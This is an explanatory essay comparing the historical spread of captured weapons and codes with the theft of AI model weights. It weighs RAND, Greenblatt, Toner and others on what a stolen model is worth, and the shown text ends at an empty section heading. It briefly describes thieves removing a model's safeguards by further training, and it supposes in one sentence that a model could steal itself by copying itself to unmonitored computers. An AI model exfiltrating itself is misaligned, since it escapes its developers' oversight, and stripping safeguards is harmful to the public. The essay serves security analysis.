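# How Fast Captured Technology Spreads, and What That Means for AI Model Weights

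## What capture means and how delay is measured

*Capture* means that an adversary obtains an object, design, program or AI model by seizure, theft or leak. Armies leave vehicles behind, spies copy blueprints, hackers download files, and people sometimes post private material online. Some captured things are in use within days, some take years to reproduce, and some are never used. This difference matters particularly to the developers of advanced AI, because the most valuable thing they make is a computer file. There are few cases so far of an adversary obtaining such a file, but the record of captured weapons, designs and codes is much longer.

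When Kabul fell on 15 August 2021, the Taliban took over much of the arsenal that the United States had given to the Afghan government's forces. Six days later, Michigan Public (2021) described photos and videos of Taliban fighters posing with captured trucks, Humvees, artillery and night-vision goggles. Posing with equipment does not show that fighters can operate it, but there is later evidence of use. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, describes Taliban units patrolling in pickup trucks and armoured vehicles, and special troops carrying American M4 rifles. Defense One (2025) reported that by December 2025 the inspector general was calling American-funded equipment and facilities the core of the Taliban's security apparatus, though its staff could not inspect any of it.

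Captured aircraft were harder to use. The US Defense Department judged that most of those it had not destroyed at Kabul airport were non-operational when their crews abandoned them. The Taliban did fly some Mi-17 helicopters over a parade and recruited former Afghan air force staff, but SIGAR expected them to have trouble finding parts and fuel. The Afghan air force had struggled with the same machines. American planners did not expect it to sustain itself before 2030, and when the United States withdrew its maintenance contractors in May 2021, fewer aircraft could fly. Unlike a rifle, which needs only ammunition and someone to fire it, a Black Hawk needs a maintenance organisation, and the Taliban had not captured one.

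### What an adversary can get hold of

Whoever captures a helicopter or a rifle can use it as it is or take it apart to learn how it works, but a finished part does not always reveal how the factory made it. Drawings show what to make, but they are no use until someone makes it. Source code, the human-readable text of a program, is more convenient than either, since anyone with a suitable computer can run it, alter it or search it for flaws.

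Adversaries also capture cryptographic keys and people. On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, with her crew, ten cipher machines, seven maintenance manuals and a stock of keys. A cipher machine scrambles messages according to a key, a changeable setting that sender and receiver share. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, the security of a well-designed system depends on the secrecy of the key, not the machine, so an enemy who has the machine still cannot read the messages without the key.

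The National Security Agency, which protects American government communications, later assessed each part of the loss separately. Its *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) judged that losing the machines posed no threat to future messages. The crew still had keys for November and December 1967, which navy rules required them to have destroyed. Those keys exposed any messages from those months that a capable adversary had recorded. By interrogating the crew, North Korean specialists saved an estimated three to six months of technical analysis.

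The agency also warned that an adversary who understood the machines this well would get far more out of any keys that a spy could supply. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who had begun working for the Soviet Union in December 1967, was already supplying keys. Prados and Cheevers (2014), in *Spy Ship Pueblo*, point out that the agency did not know this when it judged the machines useless without keys. It is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the machines reached Moscow. A few days after the seizure, a North Korean aircraft flew there with almost 800 pounds of cargo, which American officials suspected had come from the ship.

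One secret often exists in several of these forms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe for training an AI model, which may exist as code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads. An adversary can therefore get it by hacking, stealing documents or talking to the developers.

### Three clocks

How long an adversary took to benefit from a capture depends on what "benefit" means. In a hypothetical case, an army overruns an enemy position on 1 March and captures an undamaged truck-mounted radio jammer and its manual.

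| Clock | Runs from the capture until | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to use | the adversary's first operational use of the captured thing itself | 20 March, 19 days |
| Time to counter | the adversary has a working defence against it | 1 August, 5 months |
| Time to copy (first test) | a working reproduction passes its first test | 1 March two years on, 24 months |
| Time to copy (entry into service) | the reproduction reaches the troops | 1 September four years on, 54 months |

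Using the jammer takes fuel and a soldier who can read the manual. Countering it takes a laboratory that can record its signal and engineers who can modify the army's own radios to resist it. Copying it takes a factory with the right components, and a prototype that works on a test range may still be years away from production. The delay after the same capture is therefore nineteen days for use, five months for a countermeasure, and between two and four and a half years for a copy.

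The clocks need not stop in that order, and some never stop. For example, a state may learn to defeat a device that it never operates. SIGAR reports that after Kabul fell, Peter Christensen, a former director of the US Army's National Cyber Range, worried that other states would study the hardware and software of captured American roadside-bomb jammers and learn to defeat them. That would hurt American troops elsewhere even if nobody in Afghanistan ever switched a jammer on.

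### What model weights are

The AI model behind a chatbot is a *neural network*, made up of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a *weight*. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described the weights to SecurityWeek as a "very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them. At two bytes each, a trillion numbers take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

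The file produces answers only when a computer puts a user's question through a long sequence of calculations with those numbers, a process called *inference*. RAND (2024) names two things a thief would need for inference. One is the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. An engineer could memorise that plan, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weight file. The other is computing power, which for a large model means specialised chips with enough memory to hold the weights, plus the software to run them.

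Training costs far more than inference because it repeats the calculation over an enormous body of data and keeps revising the model's weights. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Inference uses the finished weights and processes only the text it is given. RAND's 2024 report cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. At that rate, $78 million would pay for inference on more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words.

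Those prices are now out of date. Newer models use more computing power per question because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, however little each answer costs. But a thief doesn't pay for training, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

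Unlike someone who captures a helicopter, someone who steals a model's weights takes an identical copy and leaves the original in place. The owner can go on selling access to the model without knowing about the theft. Recovering one stolen disk would not undo it, since the thief may have made more copies. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, then head of information security at the AI developer Anthropic, said he spent almost half the job thinking about "protecting that one file".

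The copying clock is ambiguous for model weights. A second jammer has to be built in a factory, but a captured weight file is already a working reproduction, and making another takes only as long as copying a file. Reproducing the developer's ability to train such a model, and then a better one, is a much larger task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training technique can't be run but can improve every model its holder trains afterwards. The capability is immediate only if the adversary already has the chips to run the model.

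### Four ways a model's abilities get out

An intruder or a disloyal employee may copy the weights from the data centre where the model runs, which gives them the complete model with all its capabilities. The size of the file helps the defender a little because, as RAND notes, terabytes leaving the data centre are easier to monitor than a short document describing an architecture.

An adversary may instead capture a device that carries a model, such as a drone or a laptop. The model has to fit the device's chips, so it will usually be much smaller than those in data centres. But the device also contains the chips and software needed to run the model, so the captor can use it at once if the device still works. Whether the captor can extract the file and run the model elsewhere depends on how well the maker protected the device's memory.

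In a leak, someone who legitimately holds the weights lets them out, through carelessness or against the developer's wishes, and the adversary is anyone who downloads them. RAND counted at least one such leak of a top model by 2024, and arguably two.

In *distillation*, the adversary asks the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The original weights stay where they are. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to make an existing model highly capable. The new model has its own weights, and there is no reason to expect it to match the original on topics the questions didn't cover. Distillation is a borderline case of capture, since the owner's own computers produced every answer and sent it to the adversary.

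### Tacit knowledge and complementary inputs

Technical drawings leave out some of the knowledge needed to make a technology work. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran's uranium programme, which relied on centrifuges spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions per minute. Iran had the materials and plenty of information, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. Technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a rotor. Wearing fabric gloves solved the problem, but finding this out probably took some weeks.

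*Tacit knowledge* is skill of this sort, which people gain by practice and a design does not convey. The gloves are a mild case, because the rule fits in one sentence once somebody knows it. Other skills cannot be written down. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, recalls the early years of PCR, a method for copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, which laboratories bought. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is likely to slow a weapons programme, through failures and extra cost, but not stop it.

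A weight file is more like the PCR machine than the golden hands. Much of the skill that went into training is already in the weights, so using them takes only the ability to run models, which is far more common. A thief who wants to train a successor still needs people who know how to train models.

*Complementary inputs* are the other things an adversary needs to benefit from a capture, such as materials, factories, chips, software and skilled people. The Taliban's helicopters needed spare parts and fuel, and the *Pueblo*'s cipher machines needed keys. Complementary inputs overlap with tacit knowledge, since hiring an expert brings in both, but many are ordinary goods that an adversary can buy. They can also arrive late from an unrelated source, as Walker's keys did, and make a seemingly harmless capture serious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief without the chips or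 engineers to exploit a stolen technique could instead sell it to someone who has them.

### Gaps in the record

Successful copies are better known than failed ones, because a government will parade a new weapon, while a workshop that gave up after two years leaves little for historians to find. Averages drawn from known copies therefore make copying look quicker and more reliable than it was. Secrecy biases the averages in the other direction by hiding successes. NSA noted that the North Koreans used other intelligence material from the *Pueblo* as propaganda but hid the cipher equipment, apparently because they understood its value. Walker's spying stayed hidden until 1985, sixteen years after the agency wrote its damage report. Hidden successes are probably most common with codes and software, where a success lasts only as long as the victim is unaware of it.

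The date when captured equipment counts as repaired or copied depends on how those terms are defined. According to SIGAR, one senior Taliban leader claimed that the group had repaired half of the aircraft that departing American troops disabled at Kabul airport, and another official suggested a total of six Black Hawks. Even if the number were agreed, "repaired" could mean fit for one parade or fit to fly every week. Dating a copy also requires deciding whether a reproduction with a locally designed engine counts, and whether to use the date of the first test or the first delivery.

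Measuring the time a capture saved also requires estimating how long the adversary would have taken alone, which is harder still. If a state tests a weapon four years after stealing the design, the theft may have saved it a decade or nothing at all, depending on how far its own engineers had got. The three to six months in the *Pueblo* report is an estimate of time saved, and it rests on a judgement of how fast North Korean analysts would have worked without the crew's help. Outsiders can get such judgements badly wrong. Dennis describes how intelligence agencies misread Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. They apparently assumed that Iraq would not repeat the methods of the wartime American bomb project, but Iraq was using the same type of uranium separator.

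Owners are often unsure what they lost, or when. The Pentagon told Congress that it had "low confidence" in its data on the equipment left in Afghanistan, partly because the inventory server had crashed early in 2021. NSA did not learn that the *Pueblo* had carried the old keys until the crew came home after eleven months, and by then too little of the affected traffic survived to assess the damage. The problem is worse with stolen weights because the thief takes a copy and the original stays on the owner's server. The owner may not learn the date of the capture until years later, if ever.

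## Three views of what a stolen model is worth

AI companies had suffered other breaches by December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public theft of model weights. Without a public case to show what a thief would gain from a leading model, writers argue from what the weights contain and from the history of other technologies, and they reach three different conclusions. Some hold that the weights are the capability, so a thief who has them has almost everything that matters. Others reply that the weights aren't enough, because the thief still needs chips, skilled people and an organisation able to use the model. A third group thinks the theft matters little either way, because rivals will have a comparable model within months.

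### The weights are the capability

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, makes the fullest case for this view. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them on the staff of leading AI companies. The report calls the weights the "culmination" of everything that goes into training, including chips, data and improvements to algorithms that competitors may not know about. Someone without the weights can build an equivalent model only by assembling all these inputs. A thief skips that work and can make more copies without a factory.

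RAND also concentrates on weights because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers. But few people, even inside the company, need to read the whole weight file, because they can use the model through an interface that takes questions and returns answers. This is a good reason to guard the weights first, but how easy they are to guard doesn't affect how much a thief would gain from them.

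Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) take the same position in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which security projects mattered most, and a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first. They call the weights "the end-product of that entire investment" and write that an adversary state that stole them would bypass the research and could erase years of technological advantage.

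They add that a thief can do things with a model that a paying customer can't. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many of these safeguards are in the weights. Someone who has the file can remove the safeguards by training the model further on relatively few examples, and the model keeps its other abilities. A customer who tricks a model with a clever question gets one bad answer, but a thief gets a permanently unrestricted model and can pass it on. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief also lacks a developer's legal, commercial and reputational reasons to be careful.

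The estimate of "years" comes without a calculation. The agreement between the two documents is also weaker evidence than it might be, because Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav, a co-founder of the security company Irregular, worked on both. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, could profit if developers followed the paper's advice. RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias from this conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't affect the main argument, which depends on what is in the file, but the claim about how long the advantage would last needs better support.

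### Possession is not capability

Scholars of international politics have often assumed that a country that starts behind can catch up cheaply by copying. The leader pays for the research, including the failures, and the follower copies what worked. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this advantage has shrunk a great deal for the most advanced weapons.

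They write that copying is quicker and cheaper than inventing only if the follower can acquire the necessary industry without much difficulty and the leader's know-how spreads easily. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways components can interfere with one another grows even faster. Three hundred components make about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Engineers have to find the pairs that interact, even though most never do.

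The first condition concerns what the Gillis call *absorptive capacity*, meaning the laboratories, test sites, machine tools, trained workers and accumulated knowledge that a country needs before it can use someone else's design. In the First World War a car maker could supply much of this from its existing business. Rolls-Royce, for example, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the field. Today the equipment is so specialised that civilian industry is of little help, even to a state with good spies. The ring run by John Walker, the navy warrant officer who sold cipher keys to Moscow, helped the Soviet Union learn how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could build.

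Know-how spreads less easily because much of it is tacit and no single person has all of it. An inventor in 1900 might have understood a whole machine, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could bring only a fraction of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose know-how. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the US Navy repeatedly failed to remake Fogbank, a material used in its own nuclear warheads. Few records of the process survived and almost all of the experts had retired or left, so it took ten years and more than $90 million to make the material again.

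Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing imperial Germany's quick imitation of British battleships with China's much slower attempt to match American stealth fighters. In March 2019 Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat* that the most common objection came from political scientists, who held that a state with enough political will finds a way. Gilli answered that some production techniques take years of practice, however badly a government wants them. Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars the brothers criticise, had warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019).

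How well the thesis applies to AI depends on what the thief wants to do. The Gillis write about building copies, but a stolen weight file is already a finished model, so the thesis has little bearing on how soon the thief can use it. It applies much better to a thief who wants to train the next model.

Writers who apply this view to AI base their case more on computing power, or *compute*, than on tacit knowledge. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released some impressive models in early 2025, some observers concluded that China was closer behind the United States than they had thought. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed his view less, as he explained in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He had already expected China to steal the leading American models, and expected the United States to do the same if China were ahead.

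Greenblatt expects models that speed up the labour of AI research tenfold to be easy to steal, because security will still be weak. Models that outperform top human experts will be better protected, but someone will probably steal them too. Greenblatt expects security to hold only for AI far beyond human ability, partly because AI systems will by then be helping with it. Since both sides will end up with the key early models, the difference between them will depend on how much compute each has, how long it takes to adapt to a stolen model, and how well it uses the model. Greenblatt thinks compute matters most, since the AI systems can speed up adaptation and use. Export controls should therefore cover chips that are good for inference as well as chips for training.

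This argument depends on the capability being in the weights. The file gives a thief nearly everything the owner has except compute and skill. Greenblatt also considers high security against theft very important before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who led RAND's research on compute, predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that this would matter less than people feared because America had more compute. Even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their leading models, so a country with fewer chips can still produce a model that does well in tests. But it can't run that model on the same scale. Heim suggests thinking of each running copy as a "virtual employee". A country with ten times the compute, roughly the American lead over China at the time, can employ ten times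 as many in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. His argument doesn't rely on theft, but it also applies to a stolen model, which is another route to the same parity.

This reasoning applies best to a state that wants economic growth or a large workforce of AI researchers. A gang that wants help with one cyberattack needs far fewer copies of the model, and it mostly doesn't matter how many its victim can run.

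In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee reviews the possible motives for theft and doubts two of the obvious ones. Selling public access to a stolen model would make little money, because the owner has more chips and lower costs and could undercut the thief. Studying the file would reveal the architecture but not much about how the developer trained the model. However, if the model had absorbed trade secrets during training, perhaps from the company's internal documents, a thief might extract them by asking it questions.

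Banerjee finds other motives for theft more promising. The thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, though Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if free models were only a couple of months behind. Activists might publish the weights on principle, though a government would probably avoid doing so for diplomatic reasons. The model itself could also be the thief, if it copied itself to computers that its developer didn't monitor.

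Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer is using to speed up its own research. In a hypothetical example, a country that is behind steals a model that makes AI research five times as fast, and gets the same boost. Banerjee dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it is more useful as a list of motives than as evidence about them. Banerjee also adds a large qualification to the doubt about research insight, saying that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the training secrets as well.

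### The capability spreads anyway

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that attempts to keep AI capabilities out of the wrong hands can gain a few months at most. They write that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public knowledge, other states can match the leading models within months, and anyone can download open-weight models that are not far behind.

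Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on *resilience*, the ability of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand attacks and recover from them. They point to programs that search software for flaws much faster than people can. These have been freely available for years, and defenders adopted them as standard tools. A government that relied on controls alone would also be vulnerable if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access can help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

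Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability drops quickly once somebody has reached it. Within a couple of years, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Toner compares this to a bomb that needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and eventually suspect anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

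Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to work on reducing the harm from capabilities that have spread, as well as on controlling their spread. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* takes a similar position on chips, arguing that whether defenders can harden their systems against misuse matters more than whether adversaries can ever get compute.

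Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has applied the argument to theft. In a 2024 letter reported by TIME, he wrote that closing off models "will not work" because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. He argued that closed models would therefore leave the leading systems with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups went without. Meta has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it has given its model weights away. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta planned to do the same with Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

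Other companies have joined the campaign. More than a hundred, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models in July 2026, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from that August. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The post puts the best open models about six months behind the closed ones.

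Using that gap to argue against protection has two problems. The gap may be small partly because rivals already steal or distil from the leaders. If so, better security would widen it, and a gap measured under weak security can't show that security is pointless. The second problem is with Zuckerberg's version, which argues that protection fails. That could be true even if the weights were extremely valuable, and spies would not bother to steal weights that were worth little.

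### Where the views fit together

A hypothetical case shows that all three views can be right at once. A state copies a model's weights on the day the developer finishes training. The state needs two months to get the model running, and six months after the theft someone else publishes a free model that is just as good. The theft gives the state four months with a model it could not otherwise have had. If the state has a tenth as many chips as the developer, it can run about a tenth as many copies during that time.

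The value of the theft depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If the state took six months to get the model running, it would gain nothing over waiting for the free one. If the model made AI research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, four months would yield as much research as twenty months at the old pace, provided the state had enough chips for the full speed-up. By the time the free model appeared, the state might have trained a better one.

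Toner distinguishes wanting a fixed capability, such as help with hacking a power grid, from competing to have the best AI in the world. Someone with the first goal can wait for the capability to become cheap, but a state with the second can't, because the best AI keeps improving. Toner limits the case against nonproliferation to the first kind of goal, and says that people whose aims include keeping American models from Chinese thieves hold a view not so different from Toner's own. A terrorist group may therefore gain little from theft that it wouldn't get for free within a year or two, while a rival government gains a great deal from stealing the same model.

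Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, uses a similar distinction to answer people who think weight security isn't worth the trouble. In 2025, some of them pointed out that DeepSeek appeared to have matched an OpenAI model for a few million dollars. Brundage replied that the full cost was much higher, and that some weights will be worth protecting because they cost billions of dollars or contain sensitive data, even if others aren't. Even if DeepSeek had used distillation, drawing on OpenAI's answers to train its R1 model, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests.

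Brundage would not try to keep most training techniques secret, since an engineer can pass one on in a sentence or two. But a technique is useful only to someone with the chips to apply it, and its benefit comes from producing better weights or using them better. The weights are large, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, so Brundage thinks a developer could make stealing them cost more than training an equivalent model. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the developer has published it.

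Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* combines the views similarly. It treats chips as America's main advantage, worth a year or two, and assumes that each country soon learns or steals the other's technical advances. It still calls protecting secrets and weights a key factor in building a lead in models.

### Four questions on which the views part

The remaining disagreement is about four factual questions, and the history of other captured technologies provides some evidence on each.

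| Question | Evidence that the weights are the capability | Evidence that possession is not capability | Evidence that the capability spreads anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the capability travels with the object? | People who had no part in building a leaked model soon get full performance from it | Captured things work badly without their makers' skills | Distilled or independently built models do nearly as well as the original |
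| What must the thief add? | Chips and software that are easy to buy or rent | Scarce chips, or skills that take years to learn | Much the same things that the thief would need to build an equivalent |
| Can protection still act after the loss? | Thieves quickly remove safeguards, and the owner can't disable the copies | Owners keep captured things useless by withholding keys, parts or chips | The protection works, but equivalents soon appear elsewhere |
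| How long does the stolen thing stay worth having? | Thefts that gave the thief a lead of years | Thieves so slow to use what they took that it was already obsolete | Free or cheap equivalents within months |

If strangers could run a leaked model at full strength, that would support RAND's view of how much capability comes with the weights. It would count against the Gillis' point about know-how only if the same strangers could go on to build a better model.

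What a thief needs besides the model depends partly on the scale of use. Greenblatt and Heim are thinking of states that want to run AI across a whole economy, and a shortage of chips seriously handicaps such states. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to slowly reorganise a business around AI before doing harm. So if a small group did serious damage with little equipment, that would not refute Heim.

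Whether protection still works after a theft depends on what the thief took. The owner cannot control a stolen unencrypted copy of the weights, but a thief who steals a locked device may be unable to use the weights inside. Gekker and colleagues propose such a device, a tamper-resistant module that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside its own casing.

The three views differ most on how long a stolen model stays worth having, from a few months in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay to potentially years in Gekker and colleagues' paper. The answer also depends on the starting date. Comparisons of open and closed models usually count from the day a developer releases a model to the public, but a thief could take it as soon as training ends. If the developer keeps the model in-house for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent follows six months after the release,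 a thief who took the model when training ended would have it for nine months before the equivalent appeared.

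## How long it took to copy captured aircraft, rockets and missiles

Between 1945 and 1960 Soviet engineers copied an American bomber, a German rocket and an American air-to-air missile. In each case they had an original to take apart and a government that badly wanted a copy. Even so, the bomber took almost three years from capture to first flight, and the rocket took more than three. The missile reached service in about two years.

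### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, had pressurised crew compartments and remote-controlled guns. On 29 July 1944 a B-29 with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok on its way back from a raid on Manchuria, and Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* says two more arrived that November. The Soviet Union was America's ally against Germany but still at peace with Japan, and did not want to provoke the Japanese by openly helping American bomber crews. It also wanted the aircraft, and had asked for heavy bombers three times under the American wartime aid programme. Washington refused each time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*.

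Semyon Reidel, a Soviet naval test pilot, flew the first captured B-29 on 9 January 1945, a little over five months after it landed, having relabelled the switches with the help of an English dictionary. Stalin did not order a copy until 22 June, when about a third of the time between the capture and the copy's first flight had already passed.

The job went to Andrei Tupolev, an aircraft designer whom Stalin had jailed in the 1930s. Tupolev was already working on a long-range bomber that he expected to beat the B-29 on range and payload, but Stalin cancelled it because he wanted an exact copy of the B-29 in two years. Stalin had a good engineering reason to insist on exactness, since one change tends to force others. A heavier pump, for example, may need a stronger bracket, and the extra weight then has to be cut from something else.

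Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground for reference and continued to fly the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, from which a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 drawings. Tupolev then divided the work among 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and research institutes. Each ministry had to name an official who would explain any late or faulty part to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief.

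The aluminium skin was an immediate problem because its standard thickness was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres), which Soviet mills, working in metric sizes, could not roll. Using 1.8-millimetre sheet everywhere would have made the skin 13 per cent heavier, and using thinner sheet everywhere would have weakened it. Tupolev's engineers had to work out how strong each panel needed to be and choose a Soviet thickness for it, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. As a result, the finished aircraft weighed only about one per cent more than the original.

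The engines were easier, because the Soviet Union had for years made engines under licence from Wright, the American firm that also made the B-29's engine. Tupolev got permission to use a Soviet engine descended from those licensed designs. Like the American engine, it overheated at first. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, said the Soviet engines caught fire just as the American ones did.

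Soviet factories couldn't make tyres as large as the B-29's, so Soviet agents bought some from war-surplus dealers in the West. A team under the engineer I. I. Toropov copied the fire-control system, which used electrical computers to let a gunner in one part of the aircraft aim guns in another. Western observers had thought that copying it was beyond Soviet abilities.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes further difficulties with plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants, which chemists had to analyse before anyone could try to make them. The first production plant, at Kazan, needed new templates and machine tools, and thousands of its workers had to learn new skills.

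The first copy, the Tu-4, left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, just within Stalin's two-year deadline. It wasn't yet dependable, and crews dealt with runaway propellers, de-icing failures and landing gear that would not come down. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Tu-4 did not really enter service until 1948 and 1949, and the fleet eventually reached 845 aircraft.

### The V-2 and the R-1

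The German V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and could hit a city more than 200 kilometres away. Soviet engineers reached Peenemünde, where the Germans had developed it, in May 1945, and the factories in central Germany that had built it in July. American forces had reached the factories first. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's (2000) history of the Soviet space programme, the Americans took about a hundred V-2s and the best German specialists. The Soviet teams recovered roughly a fifth as many rockets. They also found more than fifty new combustion chambers in an underground store and, eventually, a trainload of drawings near Prague.

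The Soviet Union was slow to assign its work on German rockets to a ministry. Stalin asked an official to find one, but the head of the aircraft industry turned the work down because he saw no future in missiles. The head of the ammunition industry was interested, but Stalin moved him to the atomic bomb project. The armaments ministry eventually accepted, and in May 1946 a government decree set up institutes to exploit German rocket technology.

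The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, asked in January 1947 to begin work on a rocket with twice the V-2's range. The government told him to copy the V-2 first so that Soviet industry would learn how to make and operate a large missile. Korolev warned his superiors that copying it would take more than building German designs from Soviet materials.

Materials were a large part of the difficulty in copying the V-2. Boris Chertok, an engineer who had led much of the Soviet work in Germany, describes the effort in his four-volume memoir, *Rockets and People*, which NASA published in English. According to a review of the second volume on the website Fourmilab (2012), the V-2 contained many kinds of steel and other alloys, as well as rubber-like seals, gaskets and insulation, that Soviet industry did not produce. The rocket burned alcohol with liquid oxygen,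 which boils at about minus 183 degrees Celsius. Ordinary rubber goes brittle at that temperature, so a seal made from it can leak even if it looks the same as the original.

An engineer who doesn't know why the designer chose a material can't safely replace it. The Germans might have picked a particular steel because nothing else would survive, or only because it was in stock. The drawings didn't show which, and most of the people who knew were in the United States. The reviewer concludes that copying a foreign machine may be harder than developing one from scratch.

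Guidance was just as troublesome. A V-2 had gyroscopes to sense when it was drifting off course, and small motors to move its rudders and steer it back. In Chertok's memoir, the control engineer Nikolai Pilyugin tells Korolev that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the rocket's body as well as the Germans did, but that nobody yet knew how to make the instruments.

Historians disagree about how much the captured Germans contributed. Siddiqi notes that Russian accounts have usually played down their role, while the Western press often treated early Soviet rockets as German work. Helmut Gröttrup, the leading German specialist on the Soviet side, had been an assistant to the head of guidance at Peenemünde and joined the Soviets willingly in September 1945. Soviet forces took many others to Russia at gunpoint in October 1946. The Soviet government evidently valued the Germans, since it paid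 Gröttrup 4,500 rubles a month when Korolev's deputy got 2,500.

The Germans were most useful in testing. In the autumn of 1947 the joint team launched eleven V-2s from Kapustin Yar, a new range in the steppe north of the Caspian Sea. The second one veered towards the city of Saratov, and two German specialists helped find the fault. Five of the eleven hit their targets. In only a month, German guidance experts also built a machine that simulated the rocket's flight path.

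The German specialists had much less to do with design. The CIA's *Layout of NII 88 at Podlipki*, an intelligence report on Korolev's institute, counted about 90 Germans there alongside some 3,580 Soviet employees. According to RussianSpaceWeb, almost all the German rocket specialists were living in isolation on a lake island by June 1948, and none of their own designs got past the preliminary stage. They probably helped Korolev avoid some failed launches, but they couldn't supply him with Soviet-made alloys.

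The copy, called the R-1, first flew in mid-September 1948 and swung 50 degrees off course. The second launch also failed, but the third, on 10 October, succeeded. Anatoly Zak reports in *R-1 rocket* that the factory delivered twelve rockets for these trials and that seven of the nine launched hit their targets, a better result than the team got from the originals a year earlier. The army took the R-1 into service in November 1950, more than five years after the capture.

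### The Sidewinder and the K-13

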